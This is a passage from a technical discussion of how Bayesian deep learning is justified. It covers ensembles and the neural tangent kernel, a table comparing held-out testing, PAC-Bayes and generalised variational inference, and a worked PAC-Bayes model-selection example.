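Wilson counts ensembles as approximate Bayesian averages, which would make their success an argument for Bayesian methods. But *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh) reports that ordinary ensembles trained with squared error do not correspond to a Gaussian process posterior, even when the networks are infinitely wide. The paper changes the training procedure to give ensembles that interpretation. The success of ordinary ensembles is therefore clearer evidence for averaging than for any particular posterior.

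### Which uses each argument reaches

| Argument | Point prediction | Calibration on familiar data | Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Model choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out testing | Supports it | Supports it | Only for the kinds tested | By held-out score, not by the bound |
| PAC-Bayes | Supports it unless vacuous | Limits a bounded score, not calibration itself | No support | Possible if the priors are fixed in advance |
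| Generalised variational inference | Allows it, no guarantee | Allows it, no guarantee | Allows it, no guarantee | No support |
| No warrant without a tight bound | Little force after testing | Little force after testing | Strong objection | Strong objection |
| Indifferent priors | Contradicted by good test results | Weak after testing | Open | Depends on the prior |

Good test results resolve the objection about priors only for the forecasts that a user has tested. A prior can favour functions that work well on ordinary photographs while barely constraining how they behave on X-rays, so its value for detecting unfamiliar inputs remains uncertain. Procházka's results show that the covariance that gives the best forecasts can be poor for detection, so a network may need separate tests for forecasting and detection.

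A PAC-Bayes bound can replace the evidence for choosing between models, and it needs no validation set. Suppose that, with 50,000 training examples, one model has a training error of 2% and a KL divergence of 5,000 nats, and another has 5% and 1,000 nats. The bound guarantees that their errors on new data are at most 24.4% and 15.0%, and correcting for the choice between two models changes these figures by less than 0.1 percentage points. The second model has the better guarantee, but the first may still have the lower error because both figures are only upper limits. Held-out data would usually give a sharper comparison.

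In generalised variational inference, the objective's values cannot be compared across different choices of loss and divergence, because multiplying both terms by the same constant changes the value but not the solution.
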